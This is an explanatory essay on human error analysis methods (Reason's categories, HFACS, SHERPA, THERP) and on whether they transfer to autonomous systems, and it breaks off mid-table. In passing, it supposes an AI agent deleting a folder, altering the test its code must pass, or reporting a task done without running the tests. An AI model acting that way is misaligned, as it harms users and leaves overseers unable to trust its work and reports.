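# Human error analysis and whether it can be applied to the decisions of autonomous systems

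## What is human error analysis, and what would it mean to apply it to a machine?

Human error analysis is a set of methods that safety engineers use to work out how people go wrong in hazardous work, how often, and why. Whether these methods help when a machine makes the decision is an open question. In *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (2022), Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, safety researchers at the University of York, remarked that techniques for analysing erroneous human decisions exist, but that it is not clear whether engineers can apply them to autonomous systems. They use "autonomous system" to mean one that can make decisions without human control, such as a driverless shuttle or a delivery robot. They did not try the human techniques, but devised their own procedure, Decision Safety Analysis.

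Most analysts of human error still hope to do what the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis did for the Boeing B-17 bomber, which is to find the condition that produces an error and remove it. Chapanis joined a medical laboratory of the US Army Air Force in 1942 and studied why the B-17 had so many crash landings. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021) reports that the switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and sat side by side, so busy pilots who meant to move the flaps retracted the wheels. Chapanis put a small rubber wheel on one lever and a wedge on the other, and the error almost disappeared without the pilots becoming more careful.

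Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of formal methods in which an analyst identifies the errors possible in a task and estimates their probability. According to the US National Academies, analysts included human reliability in evaluations of military systems from the 1960s. The first widely available guidance came in 1975 with a study of nuclear power plants, and the first systematic method came in 1983.

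### Three jobs

Error analysts do three jobs, and a method that works well for one may be useless for another. A bus driver approaching a British roundabout, where traffic comes from the right, can illustrate the difference.

One purpose of human error analysis is to find possible errors in advance. The analyst breaks the task into steps and lists the ways each step could fail. A driver, for example, might not look to the right, might look and miss a cyclist, or might see the cyclist and misjudge the gap. A designer can then act on the list before anyone gets hurt.

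Human error analysis also estimates how likely errors are. The human error probability (HEP) is the number of errors expected per opportunity for error. If drivers pull out in front of a cyclist in three of every 10,000 encounters, the HEP is 0.0003. Analysts adjust the HEP for performance shaping factors (PSFs), which are conditions such as time pressure or poor training that raise or lower the probability of error.

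The remaining job begins after a collision, when the investigator works backwards from the damage to what the driver did, then to the roster, sightlines or mirror that made it more likely. Some methods can do more than one of these jobs. *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems* describes HRA as a tool for both investigating past events and assessing future risk.

Some of the specialists whom Read and colleagues cite think analysts should look for errors but not estimate their probabilities, because the estimates are too uncertain. Read and colleagues make the more fundamental criticism that none of the methods they examined treats the whole system as the thing that fails. Some accidents involve no identifiable error, because people at several levels of an organisation do their normal work and the system still drifts past a safe limit. Replacing "pilot error" with "algorithm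 error" keeps this weakness, since it still attributes the accident to one part of the system.

### How an error enters a risk assessment

In the nuclear industry, the results of HRA feed into a probabilistic risk assessment, which models how accidents could unfold and how often. One of its main tools is the event tree. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in *Event tree* that the diagram starts from an initiating event and branches according to whether each system that could respond succeeds or fails. Every path ends in either safe recovery or damage to the reactor core.

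Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooling pump stops once every ten years. The automatic backup fails to start in one case out of 100, and the crew then fails to start a third pump by hand in one case out of 50. Multiplying the yearly rate of pump stops by the two failure probabilities gives 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00002 accidents a year, or one in 50,000 years.

The crew's branch is a human failure event. In *The Human Failure event*, Paglioni, Mortenson and Groth (2022) distinguish this from a human error. An operator's wrong picture of the plant is the error, and the wrong diagnosis that follows is the failure event, because the diagnosis is what affects the plant. They also report that the field has never agreed on a definition of the term. Some methods use it only for the failure of a large objective, while others use it for a single failed task. Paglioni and colleagues propose defining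 it as the failed state of an overarching objective.

This bears on machines more than it might seem to. If a controller replaces the crew, the branch "nobody starts the third pump" stays in the tree, since it records what the plant lost. The probability changes, and so do the reasons behind it. (By the definition of Paglioni and colleagues the event begins with an unintentional action by a human, so a machine version would at least need a new name.)

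Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one takes account of what has already gone wrong. Analysts use the term dependence when one error makes another more likely, as when a checker repeats the error of the person being checked. They use the term recovery when someone detects and corrects an error before it does harm. Equipment has a problem similar to dependence, which the NRC's risk glossary calls common-cause failure. The glossary gives the example of emergency diesel generators that all fail to start because of the same bad fuel. A fleet of vehicles running one version of a driving program is exposed in the same way, because every copy shares the program's flaws, whereas two bus drivers have different habits and blind spots.

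### What changes when the machine decides

Osborne and colleagues describe any system that acts in the world, whether or not it includes a person, as a loop of four stages: sensing its surroundings, understanding them by building a model of the environment, deciding how to respond, and acting. These terms refer to stages of processing and do not imply a mind. For a shuttle at the roundabout, sensing is capturing the camera image, understanding is classifying a shape as a cyclist coming from the right, deciding is choosing whether to enter or wait, and acting is operating the motor and brakes.

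In a conventional system, a person interprets the situation and decides what to do, and any choice the software makes follows rules a programmer wrote beforehand. An autonomous system builds its own model of its surroundings and chooses an action without a designer having fixed that choice in advance.

Faults in understanding and faults in deciding need different repairs, so the distinction is worth keeping. Recognizing an object in the path is a matter of understanding, and choosing how to respond to it is a decision. An office robot that fails to detect a glass door has gone wrong before it makes any choice, while one that registers a blind corner and carries on at full speed has chosen badly. Either fault can lead to a decision error, meaning the choice of an action that is unsafe or wrong in the actual situation. A shuttle that enters a roundabout while a cyclist is on it makes a decision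 error, but stopping abruptly at an empty roundabout can also be an error, since the car behind may run into the shuttle.

The 2022 York paper concludes from this model that as long as people decide, safe decision-making is mainly a human factors issue, which organisations handle through procedures, training and supervision. Once the person is removed, "it becomes a purely technical issue" that belongs to system safety engineering. The paper adds that removing the person also removes the valuable general knowledge operators use to deal with situations nobody planned for. It considers only machines with narrow abilities that operate without any human oversight.

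Other researchers expect more from human error analysis. *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (Ramos, Thieme and colleagues, 2019) reports on a meeting of 47 specialists in Trondheim. One working group observed that autonomy moves some or all decisions from a human to software, which changes the causes of accidents even where the types of accident stay the same. It concluded that existing ways of modelling risk "should not be dismissed", though they would need additions. *Exploring Performance-Shaping Factors for Human-Autonomy Teams in Automated Driving System Operations* (Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) argues for HRA specifically, rather than for risk methods in general. It treats a driver and an automated driving system as a team and argues that a common terminology would let analysts examine the tasks of both at the same level of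 detail. This is an easier case than York's, however, because the driver is still there and must take over when the car requests it.

The stages themselves lend this view some support. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, a method published in 2022 for human actions in nuclear plants and similar settings, divides mental work into detection, understanding, decision-making and action execution, and adds coordination between teams. The first four are nearly the same as the stages of the York model. The similarity is partly explained by history, since psychologists after the Second World War took much of their language for human error from computing and cybernetics.

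The York claim seems right about remedies, since a better roster or a stricter supervisor would not make a robot safer. But engineers may still learn from people who spent decades analysing decisions they could not look into. Another working group in Trondheim counted it as an advantage of software that engineers can inspect its code, which they cannot do with an operator's brain. The group conceded, however, that it is often unclear how neural networks produce their output. In those cases, an engineer trying to explain a system's decision is not much better placed than a psychologist trying to explain a person's.

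### How a learned system comes to decide

The reason is that developers train these systems instead of writing rules for them, such as a rule for cyclists. They choose a program with a very large number of adjustable parameters, run it on examples or in simulated practice, and adjust the parameters step by step so that its outputs score better. The trained program maps inputs to outputs and works well in situations like those in training, but it contains no written rule such as "give way to the right".

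An autonomous system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, including the road types, the weather, and the kinds of people and vehicles it may meet. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets in use. Ramos and colleagues give the example of a car taken to a new area where other drivers and pedestrians behave differently. Although the car itself has not changed, its past record is less useful for predicting how it will perform there.

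A system's operational design domain may not match the range of situations its training prepared it for. Engineers write the domain down as a specification, but the limits of the training depend on the data, and nobody can draw them exactly. A shuttle approved for city streets in daylight may meet a cyclist carrying a mirror, which its training may not have prepared it for. Engineers call such rare situations edge cases.

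These ideas are harder to apply to an AI agent, which is a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text) that carries out tasks using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The four stages still fit loosely, since the agent takes in text or a screenshot and acts by issuing commands. Osborne and colleagues point out that a vehicle can only make decisions about what it controls, its speed and direction, so the analyst can list the shuttle's options: enter, at one speed or another, or stop and wait. But nobody can list every option for an agent with access to a company's computers. The agent might delete a folder, email a customer or alter the test that its code was supposed to pass. Few agents have an operational design domain in any strict sense either.

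The time available for recovery also differs. A car in traffic may have a second or two to correct a bad decision, while a delivery robot in a corridor can often stop and wait with little harm. A reviewer may have hours to catch an agent's faulty edit, but a deleted database may be lost immediately.

### Four layers of transfer

A method of human error analysis has a vocabulary, a procedure, a causal model and a set of numbers. Any of these may carry over to autonomous systems without the others, so there is no single answer to whether human error analysis applies to them.

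The vocabulary of human error analysis is the easiest part to apply to a machine. Analysts distinguish a slip (a wrongly executed action), a lapse (a forgotten step), a mistake (a wrong plan) and a violation (a deliberate departure from a rule). Suppose an agent is told to change a file, run the tests and report back, but it changes the file and reports back without running the tests. An investigator can record this as a lapse and count it with similar cases, but the label only describes the missing step and is not evidence that anything like forgetting took place.

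A procedure is the sequence of steps an analyst follows. For their delivery robots, Osborne and colleagues divided the job of delivering a package into requesting the robot, loading, travelling and unloading, then looked within the journey for awkward situations such as a lift, a doorway or a blind corner. An analyst of human work would begin in much the same way, and these steps do not depend on whether a person or a robot carries the package. The procedure may still need widening for an autonomous system, which usually involves people, software and equipment. *A generic approach to analysing failures in human – system interaction in autonomy* (2020) points out that conventional methods often cover only one of these.

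The difficulties become serious with the causal model. The NRC lists mental fatigue among the factors that make operators err, which assumes that tired people miss signals and that rest helps. A driving computer does not tire, but Correa-Jullian and colleagues suggest a counterpart in degraded sensors and in exhausted memory, energy or processing capacity. This is a useful reminder of what to check, but they propose it by analogy and leave data collection to later work. The analogy also does not supply a remedy, since a dirty lens needs cleaning rather than rest.

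The error probabilities are the hardest part of human error analysis to apply to machines. The base probabilities in the NRC's method come from a database of human errors. If operators misread a certain display once in 1,000 readings, that rate reflects their eyesight, training and attention. It gives no reason to expect an image classifier to misread the display equally often, or to fail on the same readings. This does not settle whether engineers could collect similar figures for machines.

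## How do analysts classify and trace erroneous human decisions?

In an invented example, a bus driver approaches a British roundabout at 7.40 on a wet November morning. She has driven the route for three years. She slows, glances to the right, sees no car and pulls out. A cyclist already on the roundabout brakes hard, falls and breaks a wrist. Even when analysts agree on what happened, they can classify the error and trace its causes in several ways, and the method they choose largely determines what they recommend.

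### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Many analysts begin with categories that the British psychologist James Reason built on earlier work by Jens Rasmussen, a Danish control engineer. As Read and colleagues summarise it, Rasmussen held that people control their behaviour at three levels. Skill-based behaviour follows stored patterns quickly and without conscious control, like steering on a familiar road. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a situation and applies a rule from memory, such as giving way to traffic from the right. Knowledge-based behaviour is the conscious planning people use when a situation is unfamiliar and no rule fits, such as when roadworks send traffic the wrong way round a roundabout.

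*Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of Reason's memoir, recounts the incident that led him to study human error. In the early 1970s, Reason was making tea when his cat howled to be fed, and he spooned the cat food into the teapot. Both routines were so habitual that they needed little attention, and the cat had distracted him. Reason classified this as a skill-based slip because his plan was fine but his action departed from it. Lapses are also skill-based errors. Mistakes are either rule-based, when people misapply a good rule or apply a bad one, or knowledge-based, when they reason from an incomplete or inaccurate understanding of the situation. Reason thought mistakes were much harder to detect than slips because it is not always obvious what a better plan would have been.

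The bus driver could have made any of these errors. If she meant to wait and her foot slid off the brake, it was a slip. If a passenger's question made her forget her usual second look, it was a lapse. If she followed the rule "no car from the right, so go", which works on most mornings, it was a rule-based mistake. If the council had repainted the lanes overnight and she worked out wrongly who had priority, it was a knowledge-based mistake.

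The cyclist's wrist is broken in every version, but the way to prevent the accident depends on the driver's error. A pedal with more grip would prevent the slip but wouldn't correct the faulty rule. For that, the driver needs practice in looking for bicycles as well as cars. Hobbs, O'Hara and colleagues write in *Human Error Analysis for Human-Rated Space Systems* that a wrong keyboard entry may likewise need one design solution if the operator's finger slipped and another if the operator misunderstood the system.

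Reason began studying violations after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The operators let the reactor's power fall too low through a slip, then deliberately continued their test in breach of safe operating procedures. They did not really understand the physics of the reactor, and they were determined to finish. Attention and memory alone cannot explain such behaviour, so Reason turned to motives, institutions and the rules themselves. Some violations save time or effort, and some provide a thrill. Others are close to unavoidable, because organisations tend to add a rule after every accident until nobody can follow all of them and still do the job.

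Suppose the driver had entered without slowing because the timetable leaves no time to slow, and her colleagues do the same. Reason doubted that getting tough with offenders helps much in such cases, because the benefits of breaking a rule are immediate, the possible harmful consequences seem remote, and most people who break rules never get caught. He preferred to make compliance more attractive, with procedures that describe the quickest workable way of doing the job. For the bus company, that would mean a timetable drivers can keep while still slowing down.

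### What the definition takes for granted

Reason's working definition of error covers every occasion when "a planned sequence of mental or physical activities fails to achieve its desired goal", unless chance intervened. For example, someone hit by falling space debris while crossing the street has not made an error. Similarly, a golfer deserves no credit for a bad shot that bounces off a tree and onto the green.

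The definition assumes that the person had a goal and a plan for reaching it, so an investigator cannot classify the bus driver's error from a video of the roundabout. The video shows the bus moving forward, which fits a slip, a lapse, a mistake or a violation equally well. To choose between them, the investigator has to find out what the driver intended, and the driver may not be able to say. Read and colleagues note that aircrew in the wartime studies were often as perplexed by their own errors as the psychologists were.

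Reason's definition also makes error relative to the person's own goal. If a driver sees a cyclist, means to squeeze in ahead, and narrowly succeeds, she has made no error by this definition because her plan worked, although she may have committed a violation. Her choice was still unsafe, and therefore a decision error. The two kinds of error usually coincide in people, who rarely intend to cause a near miss. Applying Reason's categories to a machine requires first deciding what to treat as its intention.

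### Misjudgement

Knowledge-based mistakes include errors of judgement, which Reason explained by drawing on the work of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Economists of the 1950s commonly assumed that people weigh up their options and pick the best. Herbert Simon objected that people have limited knowledge and settle for an option that is good enough. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman described some of the shortcuts, or heuristics, that people use to judge how likely something is. They usually work, but they lead to errors in a predictable direction, which psychologists call biases.

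One of them, availability, is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A driver who has met few cyclists at this roundabout will tend to underrate the chance of meeting one. Another, representativeness, is judging a case by its resemblance to a typical one. A cyclist in a raincoat looks like someone pedalling slowly to work, and the driver may not allow for the electric motor. A third, anchoring, is adjusting a first estimate too little. A driver may judge the cyclist's speed at first glance and not revise it enough as the bicycle comes closer.

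An analyst in this tradition asks what the driver believed about the traffic and which mental shortcut could have led her to believe it. The remedy is less clear. An analyst who sees the bias as a flaw in people will want to train drivers out of it. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others regard "fast and frugal" heuristics as sensible tools for people with little time, which suggests changing the junction instead. A tighter entry curve would slow every bus enough that misjudging speed would matter less.

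The account's weakness is that analysts can easily attach a bias to almost any outcome. If the driver had waited too long and caused a collision behind her, an analyst could have blamed availability again, arguing that she had recently seen a cyclist fall. The theory predicts how people's judgements will lean on average, but it is much less useful for establishing why one person pulled out on a particular morning.

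### Which mental function failed?

Analysts can avoid some of this difficulty by asking where the processing of information broke down. The idea goes back at least to 1962, when Payne and Altman sorted errors into those of input, mediation and output. The best developed version is the set of five functions behind the IDHEAS methods of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. A research team working for the NRC derived these functions from a review of studies of cognition and behaviour, and identified immediate causes of failure for each. *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021) sets out the general method behind IDHEAS-ECA.

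The analyst describes an action and its context, picks out the critical tasks in the action, and considers which functions each task depends on. The NRC calls the failure of a function a cognitive failure mode. The analysis of the roundabout would go roughly as follows.

- Detection is noticing cues or gathering information. Did the driver notice the cyclist at all? If a windscreen pillar hid the bicycle, the company could fit a thinner pillar or a camera.
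- Understanding is putting the pieces of information together. She may have seen the cyclist but thought he was about to turn off. Clearer lane markings would make his path easier to read.
- Decision-making comes next. Perhaps she read the situation correctly and still chose to go, trusting him to brake. The company would then look at its training and its timetable.
- Action execution failed if she decided to wait and the bus rolled forward anyway. A brake that holds automatically at a standstill would help.
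- Teamwork, which IDHEAS-ECA narrows to coordination between teams, hardly applies to a driver alone in her cab. It would matter if the depot knew that a diversion had sent cyclists onto her route and nobody told her.

The functions complement Reason's categories. A failure of detection can come from a hurried habitual glance or from a deliberate search in the wrong place, and an analyst who records only that detection failed does not know which occurred. Only the fifth function covers anything beyond the individual mind, and it does not extend to the people who bought the bus.

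### From the driver to the organisation

Reason's interest in violations led him to look beyond the operator to other people in the organisation, and to develop what became known as the Swiss cheese model. In this model, an organisation has several layers of defence, such as equipment, procedures and supervision. Each layer has weaknesses, like the holes in a slice of cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The error closest to the accident is called the active failure. Latent failures are older weaknesses elsewhere in the organisation that can go unnoticed for years.

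The model does not specify which holes an investigator should look for. Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell listed them in the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which they first developed for aviation. It has 19 categories of cause at four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022) is a military adaptation with about 100 detailed codes and an opening question for each level. Investigators must establish the sequence of events and its causes before consulting the codes, and then work upwards from the person involved.

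Analysts start with what the person did or failed to do. In the roundabout case, the likely codes are a breakdown in visual scan, if the driver glanced too briefly, or a misjudged environment, if she saw the cyclist but misjudged his speed. A deliberate breach would be a "known deviation". The natural remedy at this level is to train the driver.

Analysts next ask why the driver made the error. One code covers failing to see something plainly visible because it was unexpected, which the guidance describes as a universal limitation of human attention. Others cover rain on the glass, a view blocked by the design of the workspace, and fatigue. To assess fatigue, the investigator counts how many of the previous 72 hours the driver spent awake and asleep. The remedies therefore focus on the driver's cab and roster rather than on the driver.

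At the level of supervision, the investigator might learn that drivers had complained about the pillar and that their manager did nothing. The organisational level includes inadequate infrastructure, such as poor road maintenance and signs, and the purchase of poorly designed equipment. A remedy at this level could be a new specification for the next order of buses.

Investigators must support every code with a written statement based on evidence, a rule meant to keep them honest. If they find the statement hard to write, the code probably does not apply. A more questionable rule requires each unsafe act to have at least one precondition in the individual, so an investigator will always record some condition of the driver, even when the road and the bus explain nearly everything.

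### Looking for errors before they happen

Analysts apply HFACS after an accident or a near miss. Designers and safety managers who want to find possible errors before an accident happens can use David Embrey's Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA), from 1986. The analyst starts with a task analysis, dividing the job into steps and the steps into smaller operations. The analyst then classifies each bottom-level operation by type (an action, a check, a communication and so on) and goes through a list of the ways that type can fail. For example, a person can act too early or too late, omit a check, or check the wrong object. The analyst keeps only the errors that someone familiar with the work finds credible.

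For every credible error the analyst records the consequence and then looks for a later point in the task that allows recovery. A rating of how probable and how critical the error is helps to set priorities. The last step is to propose a remedy, which may change the equipment, the training, the procedure or the organisation. A small part of an analysis of the roundabout could look like this:

| Operation | Credible error | Consequence | Recovery | Remedy |
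|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down on approach | Brakes too late | Less time to look | Stop at the line | Tighter entry curve |
| Look to the right | Omits the check | Cyclist not seen | None before entry | Practise a fixed sequence of looks |
| Look to the right | Check incomplete, because the pillar hides the bicycle | Cyclist not seen | Lean forward and look again | Thinner pillar or a camera |
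| Judge the gap | Underestimates the cyclist's speed | Bus enters too soon | Brake on entry | Teach drivers to leave a longer gap |
| Wait at the line | Releases the brake too early | Bus rolls forward | Brake again at once | Automatic holding brake |

The recovery column is probably the most useful. If the driver omits the check, no later step will reveal the omission until the bus is in the cyclist's path, so that row deserves attention even if the omission is rare. SHERPA also has a list of psychological mechanisms, based on Rasmussen's levels, but an analyst can fill in most of the table without determining what the driver was thinking. The table does not include the timetable, because keeping to time is not an operation at the roundabout. The timetable will come up only if the analyst asks what might make a driver brake late.

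### Do analysts agree?

If two investigators read the same report and classify it differently, the classification reflects their judgment more than the accident. Researchers have repeatedly tested whether investigators using HFACS agree, and the results depend on how fine the categories are.

The largest of these tests, Ergai's *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (2013), had 125 trained coders classify 95 statements of cause from real accident reports. Ergai measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.79 for the four levels, with an average pair of coders agreeing on about 85% of the statements, and 0.67 for the 19 categories, with agreement on 69%. It was 0.82 for the physical environment but only 0.46 for decision errors, the lowest of any category. Two-thirds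 of the coders classified one statement as a decision error, while almost all the rest classified it as a skill-based error.

This test was fairly easy. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016), the published version, reports that the coders were safety professionals who had just completed two-day HFACS workshops, and that the statements included five for each category. The coders did not have to work out causes from a messy report. Shappell, who helped devise HFACS, co-wrote the study. When the coders repeated the exercise two weeks later, they agreed with their own earlier answers only slightly more than they had agreed with each other.

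Smaller studies have found different levels of agreement between analysts. Reeves, Shappell and Boquet, in *Proactive Safety Management in Trauma Care*, had three trained analysts classify 1,137 disruptions to the treatment of injured patients. Their agreement was 0.68 on kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. Olsen (2011), in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, reported low consensus when air traffic controllers and human factors specialists coded incidents from military air traffic control.

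The detailed codes of the military version have proved less reliable. In *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, O'Connor (2008) examined assignments by 123 naval aviators training as safety officers. After two hours of practice with the system, each aviator analysed one of two real mishaps with the 147 codes then in use. At least half of the group chose each of seven codes for one mishap and each of ten for the other, but none of these codes reached O'Connor's threshold for substantial agreement. Two experts had picked 21 codes for the first mishap. The aviators matched the experts more often than chance would predict on only six of these codes, and did significantly worse than chance on eight.

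They agreed much more about which codes did not apply, and that can make a system look more reliable than it is. Suppose two investigators each choose ten of the 147 codes and have three in common. They agree on 90% of the list, because neither chose 130 of the codes, but they disagree about most of what caused the accident. O'Connor, Walliser and Philips (2010), in *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, found a similar pattern with 22 military officers who coded an interview about an aviation incident. The officers' overall kappa was a respectable 0.75, but on average only 22.5% of the codes that anyone selected were chosen by at least half of the officers.

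Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, complained that a favourable review of the evidence had relied on such overall figures, and reported that the Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground mishaps in October 2015 because the system was unreliable. Shappell replied that each organisation adds the detailed codes itself, that they are not part of HFACS, and that it would have been wiser to reduce their number than to drop the framework. Both have a point. The four levels seem reliable when trained analysts use them, but Ergai's figure for decision errors comes from the original categories, so the extra codes cannot be the whole problem.

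SHERPA has had smaller tests, mostly on simple machines. In 1996 Chris Baber and Neville Stanton reported a reliability of 0.9 for two expert analysts who predicted the errors people would make at a ticket machine. Two years later Stanton and Sarah Stevenage gave the method to 36 novices, who predicted errors at a confectionery machine with a reliability of 0.65. Buying from a machine is a short task with few ways to go wrong, so these results are little evidence of how well analysts could predict a driver's errors in traffic.

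Some of the disagreement comes from the terms. Reason grouped lapses with slips, as failures to carry out a plan. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the scheme to him but groups lapses with mistakes, as failures of planning. The categories are also hard to separate in practice. In the roundabout example, "She looked but did not look properly" could be a skill-based error, because the glance was a habit, or a decision error, because she chose to go on the strength of it. A company can therefore be fairly confident about whether its problems lie with drivers, conditions or supervisors, but much less confident about the type of error, including any chart showing what percentage of its accidents decision errors caused.

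### Is "human error" a finding or a verdict?

Some of the best-known researchers in the field think the problem is more fundamental than unreliable coding. At a NATO conference in 1983, David Woods called on analysts to examine the designs that induce human error, and Erik Hollnagel questioned whether human error exists as a phenomenon at all. Sidney Dekker later wrote that human error "demands an explanation" rather than explaining a failure. Read and colleagues review this debate and largely side with the critics.

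The objection is partly about hindsight. The driver has probably given the same short glance to the right on hundreds of mornings, when it was simply how she drove. It became an error when a cyclist happened to be behind the pillar. The investigator knows he was there, and so finds it hard to imagine not looking for him. People also assign more blame when the harm is worse, and if the cyclist had only wobbled, there would have been no investigation. Critics therefore want the analyst to reconstruct what made sense to the driver at the time, given what she knew and was trying to do.

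Hollnagel and René Amalberti add that people use the word "error" for three different things: the cause of an accident, the action itself, and the resulting harm. When an investigator names driver error as the cause, the inquiry tends to stop there, usually with a recommendation for more training. Woods and Hollnagel also worry that counting errors encourages managers to see people as unreliable parts to be controlled or replaced with automation. The shortcuts and adjustments that occasionally lead to harm also keep the buses running on difficult days.

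The objection also concerns the unit of analysis. HFACS covers the organisation, but it starts from the unsafe act and works outwards, and it generally stops at the organisation's edge, which leaves out factors such as the roundabout, which the bus company did not design. A systems analyst would put the council, the manufacturer, the timetable planners and the drivers on one map and ask how their decisions interact. Each of them may have made a reasonable trade-off. The manufacturer thickened the pillar to protect the driver in a crash, the council moved the cycle lane to save money, and the planners cut two minutes from the schedule because traffic had been light that summer. Read and colleagues observe that investigators readily accept such trade-offs in managers and designers but judge front-line workers by the rules. The systems analyst's recommendations would go to several organisations,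 and retraining the driver might not be among them.

Analysts who still classify errors have a good answer to some criticisms of the practice. Hobbs and colleagues wrote guidance for the human error analysis that NASA requires when it develops spacecraft for crews, and they state that its purpose is to fix problems in the system, not to find fault with individuals. They use a 2014 accident to show what can happen without such an analysis. During a test flight of a commercial suborbital rocket, a crew member unlocked a braking device too early. The craft broke up, and one of the two people on board died. The operator had apparently assumed that crews would perform this step correctly every time, and the regulator had waived the requirement to analyse hazards from human error. Accident investigators concluded that the operator had failed to protect against a single human error with catastrophic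 results.

NASA's procedure resembles SHERPA but omits probability estimates. A team that includes people who do the work identifies the functions whose loss could kill or permanently disable someone. It analyses the tasks behind those functions and the conditions in which people perform them, then lists possible errors using guide words such as "too early", "omission" and "wrong object". The guide words come from a method of Hollnagel's, despite his doubts about human error. The team then looks for what Hobbs and colleagues call error traps, which provoke a specific error in a specific task. For example, a pillar wide enough to hide an approaching bicycle is an error trap. Designers can usually remove a trap, unlike fatigue, which makes many kinds of error more likely and which nobody can eliminate. The team tries first to prevent the error, then to make it rarer and easier to correct, and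 finally to limit the harm.

The hindsight objection has little force against predictive analysis, because there is no outcome yet to bias the analyst's judgement. It is much more serious for HFACS and other schemes that start from an accident. Read and colleagues roughly accept this division. They want analysts to stop naming human error as the cause of accidents, but recommend that designers keep using predictive methods while also considering wider influences.

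The objection about the unit of analysis is harder to answer, because a complete table of the driver's possible errors can still contain nothing about the council or the timetable. But the two approaches can be combined, as in Net-HARMS, a 2018 method that draws on SHERPA to find risks across a whole network of organisations.

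## How is the probability of a human error estimated, and how accurate are the estimates?

NASA's teams can stop once they have listed the credible errors and removed the traps, but analysts of nuclear risk also need a probability for every branch of an event tree, including the branches where the crew has to act. The cooling-pump example used an invented figure, with the crew failing to start the third pump in one case out of 50. In a real analysis, the analyst needs a source for that figure.

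Some human errors can be too rare to estimate by counting errors and opportunities at a single plant. If operators start a pump by hand twice a year and fail once in 10,000 attempts, the plant will go 5,000 years on average between failures. Pooling the records of many plants is of limited help because the records are incomplete. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, explain that American plants filed reports only on errors that led to a reportable event. The files therefore omitted errors that somebody caught in time, and nobody recorded how often operators had done the same task correctly.

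Analysts therefore estimate the probability of an error. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra write in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)* that about fifty methods have been developed worldwide. Three of them, THERP, HEART and SPAR-H, cover most of the arithmetic. THERP builds the probability from the small steps of a task, while HEART and SPAR-H start with a probability for the whole task and multiply it by factors for the working conditions. To compare them, suppose that the operator who must start the third pump has been in the job for four months, works from a short checklist and has barely enough time.

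### THERP

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) came out of reliability studies at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and Swain named it in 1962. For many years, analysts of weapon systems had given almost every human action the same error probability, 0.01. The THERP handbook gives separate probabilities for actions such as reading a meter or choosing a switch.

The analyst decides which failure matters for the plant, divides the operator's work into tasks and draws a tree in which each task branches into "right" and "wrong". With two tasks, the tree has four paths. If the job requires both tasks, only one path ends in success. Its probability is ab, where a is the chance of doing the first task right and b is the chance of doing the second right if the first was done right. The probability of failure is 1 − ab.

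To start the pump, the operator must remember the step and choose the correct switch. In the tables of the 1980 draft, an operator who ticks off a short checklist omits a given step with probability 0.001. The probability of picking the wrong switch from a group that differ only in their labels is 0.003, and Swain and Guttmann put the plausible range at 0.001 to 0.01. These values apply to experienced people in normal conditions. For someone with less than six months in the job, under moderately high stress, the analyst multiplies them by four, which gives 0.004 and 0.012. This operator therefore fails to start the pump with probability 1 − (0.996 × 0.988), or about 0.016.

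The analyst then accounts for recovery from the error. A colleague who checks the work against a written procedure misses an error one time in ten, and stress doubles that to one in five. The probability that the pump stays off because of an uncorrected error is therefore 0.016 × 0.2, or about 0.003.

A designer can use the same tables to decide what to change. Grouping the switches by function lowers the chance of picking the wrong one from 0.003 to 0.001, and lines on the panel that show how the equipment connects lower it to 0.0005. When a switch turns the opposite way from what people expect, operators turn it the wrong way one time in 20 in normal conditions and, by Swain and Guttmann's estimate, half the time under high stress.

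All this assumes that the crew knows which pump to start. Swain and Guttmann gave no probability for errors of judgement because they had too few cases to work from. They also suspected that investigators used the label too freely, for instance when a pilot had misread a display or when operators had followed a bad procedure that their training had overemphasised. The final edition, published in 1983, added a curve showing the probability that a crew has still not diagnosed an event after a given time. The probability falls from 0.1 at ten minutes to 0.001 at thirty. The curve is based on elapsed time and contains little about how a crew might reach a wrong diagnosis.

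Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (1992) observed in *INTENT* that risk assessments still ordinarily left out errors that stem from decisions, partly because analysts found such errors hard to anticipate and partly because they had no method for estimating them from existing data. The field's best-founded numbers are for errors involving switches, valves and meters, and it has always been weak on decision errors.

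### What is a second checker worth?

The colleague in the pump example had a table value of his own. Often the analyst knows only how well each person performs alone, and has to work out how much more likely the second error becomes once the first has happened. THERP has five levels of dependence for this. If N is the probability that the second person errs when working alone, the probability of a second error after a first is:

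- zero dependence: N
- low: (1 + 19N) / 20
- moderate: (1 + 6N) / 7
- high: (1 + N) / 2
- complete: 1

Suppose two technicians check the same valve, and each of them, working alone, would miss a wrong setting once in 100 checks.

| Dependence | Second checker misses what the first missed | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | 0.06 | 1 in 1,680 |
| Moderate | 0.15 | 1 in 660 |
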